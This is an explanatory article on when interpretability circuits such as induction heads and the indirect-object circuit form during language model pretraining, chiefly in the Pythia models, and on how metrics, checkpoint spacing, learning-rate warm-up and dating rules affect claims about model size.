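# When circuits appear during language model pretraining, and whether model size changes the timing

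## What a circuit is, and how training time is counted

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. In pretraining, developers start with random values for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, and adjust them many thousands of times to improve its predictions on a very large body of text. People mostly can't read the resulting program, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse-engineer it. Researchers in this field usually explain models in terms of circuits. A circuit is the small part of a model's computation that carries out a given task, such as continuing a repeated phrase or making a verb agree with its subject.

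Most research on circuits uses finished models. Some developers also keep checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from particular moments of training, and researchers can look for the same circuit in each one to see when it appears. The best-known result of this kind is that certain circuits appear after roughly the same amount of text in models of very different sizes. The significance of that result depends on what the circuits consist of and what unit is used to measure the amount of text.

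### The parts of a transformer

Almost all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and, for each position in the text, keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. At the start, this vector encodes only the token and its position. It then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads the vector and adds something to it.

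Attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) add information to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key computed from that position and each earlier one; the better the match, the larger the share of the head's attention that goes there. The head then copies some information from the positions it attends to into the stream at the current position. Separate sets of weights determine which positions a head attends to and what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately. MLPs process each position on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next.

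Every component adds its output to a shared stream, so we can ask what a single head contributes. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the interactions between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, add that it should be the smallest faithful subgraph. To test faithfulness, they run the model on a normal sentence but replace the values on edges outside the circuit with those from a sentence that calls for a different answer. If the model still gives the original answer, the circuit was enough to produce it. Circuits that pass often include less than 5% of a model's edges.

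### Four mechanisms

**Induction** is the simplest of the four. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model with this mechanism raises the probability of "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the last time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, trace this to a pair of attention heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The stream at "sat" now holds "sat" together with a record that "cat" came before.
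2. An induction head, in a later layer, operates at the second "cat". Its query in effect looks for positions that "cat" preceded. The key at "sat" matches because of step 1, so the head attends to "sat" and raises its logit.

The rule works for any tokens, including random ones, so it isn't a memorised table of common phrases. It needs two layers because all the heads in a layer read the stream at the same time. In a one-layer model, the key at "sat" can reflect "sat" and its position but nothing about "cat", so the second "cat" has nothing to match. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads never form in ordinary one-layer models. When they changed the architecture so that each key mixed in the key of the preceding token, one-layer models gained the large improvement in using earlier context that otherwise requires two or more layers. Neither head helps with repeated text on its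 own, which is one reason to suspect the pair might form abruptly.

The weights of large models are much harder to read, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). A head can meet this definition even if no one has located its previous-token partner.

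**Indirect object identification** is the task of finishing sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here "Mary". GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that its circuit for this task works roughly by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

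1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name is a repeat, along with its position. Induction heads produce much the same signal by a longer route. Previous-token heads copy "John" onto the following token, "and", and the induction heads then attend from the second "John" to that "and".
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) operate at the last token, "to". They attend to the second "John", pick up the signal and write it into the queries of the name-mover heads, which lowers the attention those heads pay to either "John".
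3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to the names in the sentence and copy what they attend to. With "John" suppressed, most of their attention lands on "Mary" (0.59 on average across the test sentences).

In this circuit, induction heads provide evidence that "John" is a repeat, instead of predicting the word after it as they usually would. The full circuit has 26 heads, including backup and negative name-mover heads. The backup heads do little until a researcher disables the regular name-movers, and then they take over the copying. The negative heads make the correct name less likely, which Wang and colleagues guess is a form of hedging that limits the loss from confident mistakes. The account explains attention heads much better than MLPs. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

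The circuit in the Pythia models, which supply most of the evidence on timing, is similar but not identical. Tigges and colleagues found name-mover and S-inhibition heads in every Pythia model they examined that could do the task. They also found copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared and that the model is on course to predict again. These heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia, mainly by lowering the probability of "John". The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate-token heads, so it relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name. This gives some reason to expect induction heads to appear before the indirect-object circuit, or at least no later.

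**Greater-than** is the task of continuing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number greater than 32. According to Tigges and colleagues, successor heads and induction heads both support it. Successor heads recognise an item in an ordered series and raise the logit of the next one ("12" after "11", "Friday" after "Thursday"). MLPs also matter. Earlier work studied the relevant MLPs and their neurons, but Tigges and colleagues consider their general behaviour poorly understood and track only the heads through training.

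**Subject-verb agreement** is the task of preferring "are" to "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", where the nearest noun is singular but the subject is plural. In the Pythia models, as in the models of earlier studies, MLPs contribute most to this task and attention heads contribute little. That makes it harder to tell from a model's internals when agreement appears than when the other three do. Researchers can follow a recognisable type of head through training for induction or name-moving, but agreement has no comparable named component, so they have to date it from the model's behaviour or from the circuit as a whole.

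### Updates, batches and tokens

Training proceeds in updates. For each one, the training software takes a batch of text sequences, measures how well the model predicts every token in them, and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. Three numbers then give the amount of text so far:

token count = updates × batch size × context size

The batch size is the number of sequences per update, and the context size is the number of tokens per sequence. A run with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens reaches 2.1 billion tokens after 1,000 updates, while a run with 256 sequences of 512 tokens needs 16,000 updates. Both models have then processed the same amount of text, but the second has had sixteen times as many weight updates. Reporting that a circuit appears "at 2 billion tokens" therefore measures training time in tokens rather than updates, and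 the two measures give the same comparison between runs only when the runs process the same number of tokens per update.

Token count can also exceed the amount of distinct text a model has trained on, because repeated passes through the dataset add to the count without adding new text.

### The Pythia models

To compare sizes properly, a researcher needs a family of models that differ in size and as little else as possible, with plenty of checkpoints. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, built one for this purpose. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (a model's parameters are its weights). There are two runs at each size, one on the Pile, a public collection of English-language datasets, and one on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicate documents. Within each set of eight, every model sees the same data in the same order. Every update uses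 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which makes 2,097,152 tokens, and every run lasts 143,000 updates, or 299.9 billion tokens. (The copy without near-duplicates has only about 207 billion tokens, so those runs go through it roughly one and a half times.)

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Peak learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 10.0 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 6.0 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 3.0 |
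| 1.0B | 16 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1.6 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 1.2 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 1.2 |

The model names are only a rough guide to size. The 1.0B model has 128 attention heads, a third as many as the 410M model, because it is wider but shallower. In the smallest model, most of the parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving those tables out of the count, which gives a range of 19 million to 11.3 billion parameters. That is a factor of about 600, compared with about 170 going by the names.

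Using the same batch size for every model was unusual, because developers normally give small models smaller batches. With the batch sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the 70M model would have had batches an eighth as large. At any given token count, the small Pythia models have therefore had fewer updates than small models usually get. Biderman and colleagues found no problems with training, and their models were about as good as others of the same size, but these results don't show whether the batch size affected when particular circuits formed.

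They saved each model at 154 points: at update 0 (random weights), at updates 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, and then at every thousandth update up to 143,000. The table converts some of these and includes one update without a checkpoint because it matters later. The last column assumes that the learning rate rises linearly.

| Update | Token count | Share of the run | Learning rate, relative to its peak |
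|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | under 0.001% | under 0.1% |
| 64 | 134 million | 0.04% | 4% |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 2.10 billion | 0.70% | 70% |
| 1,430 (no checkpoint) | 3.00 billion | 1% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 4.19 billion | 1.4% | just under 100% |
| 3,000 | 6.29 billion | 2.1% | just under 100% |
| 10,000 | 21.0 billion | 7% | 99% |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 100% | 10% |

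Pythia's checkpoints are dense early in training, when little has happened yet, and sparse soon afterwards. There are none between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens, and after that they are 2.1 billion tokens apart. Olsson and colleagues, working with their own models at Anthropic, reported that induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Only one Pythia checkpoint, at update 2,000, falls inside that window.

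Until 31 March 2023, the public Pythia models were a preliminary set, in which the 160M, 410M and 1.4B models used batches of about 4 million tokens. Update 1,000 of one of those three models comes after about 4.2 billion tokens, so the conversion above is off by a factor of two for older work that used them.

### The learning rate and its warm-up

The size of each update depends on the learning rate, a number that multiplies the change the training algorithm proposes. Developers of GPT-style models usually begin with a very low rate and raise it over the early updates, which is called warm-up. *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* argues that warm-up helps because the proposed changes are too large early on, and a low rate limits the actual changes. The paper also notes that warm-up is especially popular with larger batches and that researchers have only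 a limited understanding of why it works.

The learning-rate warm-up in Pythia overlaps with the period in which the circuits form. Biderman and colleagues list a warm-up setting of 0.01 for all model sizes, followed by a cosine-shaped decline to a tenth of the peak rate at the end of the run. EleutherAI, the research group that trained Pythia, published a configuration file for the 12B model with the same warm-up setting, a peak of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and a floor of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. (The paper and the file disagree on weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. The paper lists 0.01 and the file 0.1.) If the warm-up setting is a fraction of the 143,000 updates, warm-up lasts 1,430 updates, or 3.0 billion tokens. The checkpoint at update 1,000 therefore falls within warm-up, and the one at update 2,000 is the first after it.

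Warm-up ends at the same update in every Pythia model, during the same stretch of training in which induction heads form. This complicates comparisons between sizes. If the rising learning rate helped trigger a circuit, the circuit would tend to appear at similar token counts in all sizes, for a reason unrelated to how much text a model needs. Olsson and colleagues reported that the window in which induction heads formed in their own models did not appear to match any scheduled change in learning rate, warm-up or weight decay. That is reassuring about induction heads in general, but they checked different runs with a different schedule.

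The peak learning rate falls with model size, from 10 × 10⁻⁴ at 70M to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at 12B, so at update 1,000 the smallest model trains with a rate about eight times that of the largest. If larger models would form a circuit sooner at an equal learning rate, their lower rate might cancel the advantage, and the Pythia checkpoints would show no effect of size even though there was one. Lower peak rates for larger models are common practice, so the comparison is still fair between models as people actually train them, but it is poor for isolating the effect of size.

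### Two questions about timing

At a given token count, all eight sizes of Pythia model have seen the same text in the same order, received the same number of updates, and reached the same point in the warm-up. If a circuit emerged at the same token count in every size, any of these could be the cause. Telling them apart would require training runs that vary the batch size, the context size or the data separately.

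Researchers use "phase change" for a rapid change in a head's score or in the model's behaviour after a flat period. Whether a change looks rapid depends on how often researchers measured it. A head that takes 200 million tokens to form and one that takes 1.5 billion can both be absent at update 1,000 and complete at update 2,000, so they would look identical in the released checkpoints.

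## How the emergence of a circuit is measured and dated

To date a circuit, a researcher needs a quantity to track across checkpoints and a rule for picking one point on the resulting curve. Both choices can shift the date by a factor of two or more, which matters a lot when testing whether model size changes the timing.

### Task performance

The most direct measure is how well the model does the task. For indirect object identification, Tigges and colleagues use the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, across 70 test sentences. At zero the model has no preference, and at 2 it gives the right name about 7.4 times the probability of the wrong one.

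Greater-than and subject-verb agreement each have several right answers, but the logit difference only works with one right and one wrong answer. The metric for these tasks is instead the probability difference, over 200 sentences per task. In greater-than, for a war that began in 1732, this is the total probability of 33 to 99 minus that of 00 to 32. For agreement, it is the probability of verb forms that match the subject minus that of forms that don't.

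The logit difference has no ceiling, while the probability difference can't exceed 1 and flattens as it gets close. Suppose a model puts all its probability on two candidates and its logit difference rises steadily from 0 to 5 in steps of 1. The probability difference goes 0, 0.46, 0.76, 0.91, 0.96, 0.99, a quick rise followed by a plateau. A greater-than curve and an indirect-object curve can therefore differ in shape for reasons unrelated to learning. Comparisons between model sizes on one task aren't affected.

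### Scores for individual heads

Task performance gives no information about the mechanism, so researchers also score heads by their behaviour. For induction heads the standard measure is the prefix-matching score, which Olsson and colleagues introduced. Take a random sequence of n tokens, repeat it once, and compute:

prefix-matching score = (1/n) × the sum, for i from n + 1 to 2n, of the head's attention from position i to position i − n + 1

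When a sequence of n = 50 tokens is repeated, the token at position 60 first occurred at position 10, so an induction head should attend from position 60 to position 11. The score is the average of this attention over the second copy and runs from 0 to 1. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses n = 50, or half the context size if that is smaller, and tracks the highest-scoring head in the model.

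A score above zero isn't always evidence of an induction head. With a context of four tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a quarter of it. Aoyama and colleagues simulated random attention and found that, to stand out from chance at the 1% level, a head would need to score 0.72 with a context of 4 tokens, 0.35 with 8 and 0.16 with 16.

Logit attribution measures a head's effect on the prediction, whereas prefix matching measures only where the head attends. It converts the head's output directly into logits, keeps the positive contributions, and compares the amount that goes to the correct token with the amount that goes to the other tokens in the sequence. It misses any effect the head has through later layers. In the natural-text runs by Aoyama and colleagues, the two scores correlated so closely that they mostly report prefix matching. On some of their artificial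 datasets, however, they found heads with low prefix-matching scores and high logit attribution, and they don't know why.

Tigges and colleagues score the other types of head with measures from earlier work:

| Head type | Score |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Average attention to the token immediately before |
| Duplicate-token | Average attention to the current token's earlier copy, on a repeated sequence |
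| Name-mover | Share of names that appear among the head's top five logits when the head is given that name to copy |
| Successor | Share of items (numbers, weekdays, months) for which the head raises the correct next item above every other item in the set |
| Copy-suppression | Share of the head's effect on the model's predictions that remains after researchers remove everything except copy suppression |

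The name-mover score measures whether a head would output a name if it attended perfectly to that name. It doesn't measure whether the head would attend to the right name in a real sentence, so a head could score perfectly before any S-inhibition heads exist to steer it away from the repeated name. A rise in this score therefore dates the copying step, and the complete indirect-object circuit may form later.

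### Recall by the whole model

A head can have the right attention pattern without yet having much effect on the output, so Aoyama and colleagues also measure how well the whole model predicts the second copy of a repeated random sequence. Accuracy is the share of positions where the correct token is the model's top prediction. Mean rank is the correct token's average place when all tokens are sorted from most to least probable, so lower is better.

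Accuracy tends to rise later because it gives no credit for partial progress. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model can move the right token from last place to second without changing its accuracy. In a 125-million-parameter model trained with a batch size of 16 and a context size of 128, all four measures changed abruptly at around the same time, with accuracy slightly behind the others. In a run with a batch size of 512, mean rank improved sharply, but accuracy made it look as though the model had failed to learn the task. Dating the circuit by accuracy alone would therefore have shown no emergence in that run.

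### Finding a circuit at every checkpoint

A head score doesn't establish that the model uses the head for a particular task. For that, Tigges and colleagues searched for the circuit itself at each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. With four tasks, that comes to 616 searches per model size. The accurate way to test an edge is to corrupt it and run the model again, but the number of runs then grows with the size of the model. They instead used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates the importance of all edges together in a fixed number of passes:

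1. Run the model on a normal sentence and on a corrupted one that calls for the other answer, and record what each edge carries in both cases.
2. Compute how strongly the loss (the error measure) responds to a small change in what each edge carries. This is the gradient. The "integrated" version averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the normal input, because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an important edge.
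3. Multiply that gradient by the difference between the corrupted and normal values. The result estimates how much the loss would change if the edge carried the corrupted value.
4. Build a circuit from the edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, and search for the smallest one that keeps at least 80% of the whole model's performance. The search starts with a range from one edge to 5% of all edges.

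Even so, the researchers left out the 6.9B and 12B models because they required too much compute. They also acknowledge that an 80% circuit may be missing parts, and that the best-known test for completeness takes too much compute to use routinely.

The method is unreliable before the model can do the task. A model that has learned nothing about indirect objects has a logit difference near zero on both the normal and the corrupted sentence. Corrupting an edge barely changes the result, so the edge scores are mostly noise. The threshold for counting as a circuit is also very low. If the whole model's logit difference is 0.05, a circuit only has to reach 0.04, and a few arbitrary edges might do that by accident. Tigges and colleagues say that circuits from these early checkpoints are "generally not meaningful". A circuit's first appearance in the search results therefore can't show when it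 emerged, and they rely on task performance and head scores for timing.

Their head scores depend partly on the search, because at each checkpoint they sum the scores of only the heads in the circuit. Suppose an induction head has been working since 2 billion tokens, but the search first includes it in the greater-than circuit at 6 billion. The summed curve rises at 6 billion, though the head itself hasn't changed. So their curves show when a type of head joins the task's circuit, which could be later than when the head forms.

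### Turning a curve into a date

The simplest way to date a circuit's emergence is to find the first checkpoint at which its score exceeds a fixed threshold. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) dates induction heads and heads that follow grammatical relations this way. The choice of threshold is a judgement call, and the method can miss weak circuits, because a head whose score levels off at 0.4 never crosses a threshold of 0.5, however suddenly it formed.

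Another option is to date the change to the point where the measured curve is steepest, as *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) does for a masked language model learning grammar. This needs no cut-off and finds the fastest part of the change, usually in the middle. But one noisy jump between neighbouring checkpoints can be steeper than a longer, more meaningful rise. The date also depends on whether one computes the slope per token or per doubling of tokens.

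Aoyama and colleagues fit three connected straight lines to the score curve, one each for the initial flat period, the rise and the plateau. The join between the first two lines, which they call a knot, is the emergence point. It dates the start of the change, and the slope of the middle line shows how fast the score rises. They later fit a regression that predicts the emergence point from batch size and context size. The method assumes that the curve has this shape, so it suits a single clean rise better than one that comes in two stages or later reverses. The knot can also fall between two checkpoints, which makes the date look more precise than the data behind it.

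The rules for dating a circuit can disagree about which of two models developed it first. For example, suppose the best prefix-matching score in two made-up models rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.8. The rise starts earlier in model A (at 1.0 billion tokens, compared with 1.2 billion in model B) but ends earlier in model B (at 1.6 billion tokens, compared with 2.0 billion in model A).

| Rule | Model A (billion tokens) | Model B (billion tokens) | Earlier model |
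|---|---|---|---|
| First knot | 1.00 | 1.20 | A |
| Threshold of 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.30 | A |
| Threshold of 0.4 | 1.50 | 1.40 | B |

The steepest-slope rule can't choose a point on a straight line, but real curves usually bend at both ends. If the bends were symmetrical, the rule would pick the midpoints, 1.50 and 1.40. Model A starts earlier and model B finishes earlier, so either ordering can be correct. Whether model size appears to affect timing therefore depends on whether a paper dates the start, middle or end of the change, and two papers using different rules can reach opposite conclusions from identical curves.

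### Why the same change can look sudden or gradual

Plots of training usually have a logarithmic token axis, which gives each tenfold increase the same width. This makes early changes look more gradual than they would on a linear axis, and late changes more sudden. Pythia's run, from update 1 to update 143,000, covers about 5.2 tenfold increases. A change that lasts from 2 to 8 billion tokens takes up about 12% of the logarithmic axis but only 2% of a linear one, where it would look like a vertical line. A change from 100 to 200 billion tokens takes up 6% of the logarithmic axis and a third of a linear one.

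Summing head scores usually smooths the curve, because heads that each form abruptly but at different times add up to a ramp or a staircase. Aoyama and colleagues instead take the highest-scoring head at each checkpoint, which keeps the first abrupt rise visible. The sum also tends to grow with the number of heads in the circuit, and Tigges and colleagues found that larger models have larger circuits.

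Normalising each summed score across checkpoints puts the curves on a common scale but removes information about strength, so a weak rise in one model can look the same as a strong rise in another. It can also change the apparent timing. If one head reaches a score of 0.6 at 3 billion tokens and a second reaches 0.6 at 100 billion, the sum divided by its highest value stays at half height for most of the period in between. This makes it look as if half of the mechanism arrived late, even if the first head was enough for the task.

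All-or-nothing measures can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a task requires five tokens in a row to be right, and a model's chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 50% to 90%. Its chance of getting all five right goes from 3% to 59%. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues used similar reasoning to challenge the idea of "emergent abilities", which seem to be absent in small language models and appear unpredictably in larger ones. They argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric, and that smoother metrics showed smoother improvement. They were discussing jumps between model sizes, but the same reasoning applies to jumps during training.

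The argument that abrupt changes come from the choice of metric doesn't account for the results on attention heads. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* addresses this argument and reports that its abrupt changes remain with continuous metrics and no thresholds on either axis. In the plots by Aoyama and colleagues, prefix matching, logit attribution and mean rank all change abruptly, although none of them is all-or-nothing like accuracy. The metric argument is still a good reason to distrust a date based only on accuracy.

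A continuous score can also exaggerate how sudden a change is. An attention head, for example, uses an exponential function (the softmax) to turn its raw query-key match scores into attention shares that add up to 1. Suppose that a position has 100 tokens in view, and that the raw score for the correct one rises steadily through 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 while the others stay at 0. The correct token's share of attention goes 1%, 7%, 36%, 80%, 97%. A prefix-matching score would start flat, rise steeply and then level off, although the underlying match improved at a constant rate. An abrupt prefix-matching curve shows that the head's behaviour changed quickly, but it doesn't establish that its weights did.

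### The gaps between checkpoints

Released checkpoints can date a circuit's emergence only to the interval between two checkpoints, whatever dating rule is used. Pythia, for example, has no checkpoints between 1.07 and 2.10 billion tokens. If a circuit formed at 1.1 billion tokens in the 70M model and at 2.0 billion in the 12B model, the checkpoints would not reveal this nearly twofold effect of model size.

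Pythia's checkpoints at 0.54, 1.07, 2.10 and 4.19 billion tokens are each about a factor of two apart. The next checkpoint is a factor of 1.5 later, and by update 10,000 the ratio between neighbouring checkpoints has fallen to about 1.1. The checkpoints can therefore show that an early circuit appears "at the same token count" in every size of Pythia model only to within about a factor of two.

Researchers who train their own models can choose when to save checkpoints. Aoyama and colleagues train for 1 billion tokens and save 30 checkpoints: at 250,000 and 500,000 tokens, then every million up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million after that. They also use Pythia because they consider it the only available model family with early enough checkpoints.

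The first checkpoints in other public model families come too late in training to date early circuits precisely. OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, has checkpoints every thousand updates. Aoyama and colleagues put the first at about 4 billion tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), which compares three models of roughly 1 billion parameters, gives 2 billion for the 1B version it uses. OLMoE, a related model that sends each token through only some of its MLPs, has its first public checkpoint at 20 billion tokens. Xu finds that induction heads are already present at that checkpoint, but they could have formed at 2 billion tokens or at 19 billion, so the OLMoE checkpoints can't be used to tell whether the timing matches Pythia's.

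Researchers often skip some of the available checkpoints to save computation, so a sharp step in a plot may be only a line joining two distant measurements. Xu cautions that an apparently abrupt change in OLMo between 117 and 264 billion tokens could look sharper or smoother with a different set of checkpoints.

### One head, several dates

Head 4 in layer 4 of Pythia 1B (L4H4, counting from zero) shows how much these choices matter. It is the strongest induction head in the finished model. Xu measured it in two ways at ten checkpoints, using 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each sequence contains a random pair A B among filler tokens and ends in a second A.

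Induction selectivity is a head's attention from the second A to B, divided by its baseline attention to other positions. A value of 1 means no preference for B, and Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity is above 50.

The participation ratio ignores where the head attends and measures how varied its outputs are. Xu collects the head's output vector at the second A for all 2,000 sequences, stacks the vectors into a matrix and computes its singular values, which indicate how much of the output lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Then:

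participation ratio = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the square of the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the squares

If every output lies along one direction, the ratio is 1. If the outputs are spread equally over 30 directions, it is 30. (Elsewhere, "participation ratio" usually refers to a different formula for the same idea.)

The token counts below are update numbers multiplied by 2,097,152, because Xu's tables give inconsistent counts for some early checkpoints. One table lists update 64 as 67 million tokens, half the correct figure.

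| Update | Token count | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 3,000 | 6.29 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 10,000 | 21.0 billion | 35.6 | 150.7 |
| 38,000 | 79.7 billion | 26.4 | 147.9 |
| 143,000 | 299.9 billion | 28.3 | 181.6 |

This head had changed by 0.54 billion tokens according to its participation ratio, and had become an induction head by 6.29 billion according to the selectivity threshold. Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead and concludes that the participation ratio rises before, or together with, the induction pattern.

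However, the early rise is weak evidence that induction had begun. At 0.54 billion tokens, the head's selectivity was 0.2, so it attended to B much less than to a typical position. Its outputs had become varied, but many kinds of head produce varied outputs. Xu warns that the ratio detects specialised heads in general and can't identify induction heads without the selectivity test. The ratio also halved at the next checkpoint before rising again, so it didn't build up steadily towards the later behaviour.

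The size of the lead depends heavily on which checkpoints Xu sampled. Pythia has checkpoints at updates 1,000 and 2,000, but the table for this head skips both, so it shows only that L4H4 crossed the threshold somewhere between 1.07 and 6.29 billion tokens. A three-piece fit wouldn't help, because there are no measurements in that interval to locate the knot.

In the same paper, Xu estimated the noise in the selectivity score by computing it for random target positions, 500 times at each of five checkpoints, and also listed the highest genuine induction selectivity of any head. At update 1,000, or 2.10 billion tokens, the best head in Pythia 1B scored 125, while the noise had a 99th percentile of 1.5 and a maximum of 7.3. (The maximum is unreliable at other checkpoints. At update 5,000, a random target scored 256, higher than any genuine induction score.) So at least one head was well past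 the threshold of 50 by 2.10 billion tokens, a third of the token count at which the main analysis dates the circuit's formation.

Xu doesn't identify that head. It could be L4H4, in which case the participation ratio led by a factor of four at most. It could also be L5H7, which scored almost as high at update 3,000 and faded later in training. In another of Xu's tables, one of the finished model's three induction heads passes the threshold at about 0.5 billion tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of formation at about 6 billion.

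## Induction heads: the sudden change early in training

The best-known result on when a circuit forms comes from Olsson and colleagues, who followed induction heads through the training of 34 transformers. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared within one short stretch early in training. During that stretch, the models also became much better at in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues argue, on evidence they call preliminary, that induction heads cause most of this improvement. The timing and the causal claim are supported by different experiments, and the evidence for both is much stronger in small models than in large ones.

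### The models and their checkpoints

Three series of models supply most of the evidence on timing.

| Series | Layers | Width of the residual stream | Checkpoints per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention heads only | 1 to 6 | 768 | 200, about 50 million tokens apart |
| Small, with MLPs | 1 to 6 | 768 | 200, about 50 million tokens apart |
| Full-scale (13 million to 13 billion parameters) | 4, 6, 10, 16, 24 and 40 | 512 to 5,120 | 14 or 15, mostly at doublings of the update number |

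The remaining models are variants of the small ones. Some were trained only on internet books, and some have a modified architecture that makes it easier for induction heads to form.

The models in the small series differ only in depth, with the same width and 12 heads per layer, so the full-scale series is the better test of model size. Within a dataset, every model processed the same examples in the same order, and none processed the same text twice. The full-scale models also had equal numbers of tokens per update until update 2,048. These runs therefore have the same limitation as Pythia's, because two models that change at the same token count also change at the same update. Each model was trained only once, so a modest effect of size would be hard to distinguish from the effect of the random seed.

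### The in-context learning score

A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Olsson and colleagues use it to define a simple score:

in-context learning score = loss on the 500th token − loss on the 50th token, averaged over 10,000 examples of 512 tokens

If a model makes good use of the extra 450 tokens of context, its loss is lower at position 500 than at position 50 and the score is negative. People usually quote the size of the gap without the sign. The gap was under 0.15 nats before the change and about 0.4 afterwards. A gap of 0.15 nats means that the right token gets, as a geometric average, 1.16 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, and a gap of 0.4 means 1.49 times as much.

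The choice of positions 50 and 500 is arbitrary, but it doesn't seem to matter much. Olsson and colleagues also compared the last token of an 8,192-token context with various earlier ones, and the gap still varied only slightly between models.

Surprisingly, the gap stays near 0.4 nats for the rest of training and is about the same in a two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of the context. After that, large and small models improve by similar amounts. The gap is therefore useful for timing the change but is a poor measure of ability. A further 0.4 nats is presumably harder to gain from a lower starting loss, so a constant gap could hide a good deal of later learning.

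### The bump in the loss curve

A language model's loss normally falls steeply at first and then more and more slowly. Olsson and colleagues found one exception in their models with two or more layers, a bump where the loss falls faster again for a while before flattening out. The bump coincides with the rise in the in-context learning score and the heads' prefix-matching scores. Because the loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, a new skill has to improve many predictions to change it visibly. Learning arithmetic, for example, would barely lower the loss.

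One-layer models never form induction heads. Their loss curves have no bump, and their in-context learning scores never improve much. In the small series, the loss curves of deeper models first separate from the one-layer curve at the bump.

Olsson and colleagues compared the model's loss on individual tokens before and after the bump, using the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Most of the changes involve repeated text. The phrase "The Dursleys" is four tokens long and appears several times, and the model gets much better at predicting its last token. However, it gets worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Dursley" has followed "Mrs" until then and the model now predicts it again. This mistake is better evidence for induction than the improvement, because many mechanisms could help with a repeated name but far fewer would produce this error.

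### Which date to quote

Olsson and colleagues give two ranges in their paper for when the change happens, and they don't explain the difference. They place it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the main text, "maybe 1-2% of the way through training" for large models, and at approximately 1 to 3 billion tokens in the details on the small models.

For models of one to six layers, 1 to 3 billion tokens is the safer figure, because it refers specifically to those models and they have dozens of checkpoints within either range. For the full-scale models, 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is the only figure available, and it is more precise than the checkpoints allow. The full-scale models with up to 16 layers have checkpoints at 1.07, 2.15, 4.29 and 8.59 billion tokens, so only one checkpoint falls within that range. The timing is slightly less precise for the 24-layer and 40-layer models, because their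 number of tokens per update increased after 2.15 billion tokens, which made the later checkpoints further apart.

This limits what the paper can show about model size. I wouldn't infer an effect of size from the mismatch between the two windows, although on their face they suggest that large models form induction heads later than small ones. The main text applies the 2.5 to 5 billion window to models of all sizes, and the small and full-scale series used different versions of the dataset. The paper supports the weaker claim that across a thousandfold range of sizes, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, the point in training when induction heads form doesn't shift by much more than the gap between neighbouring checkpoints, about a factor of two.

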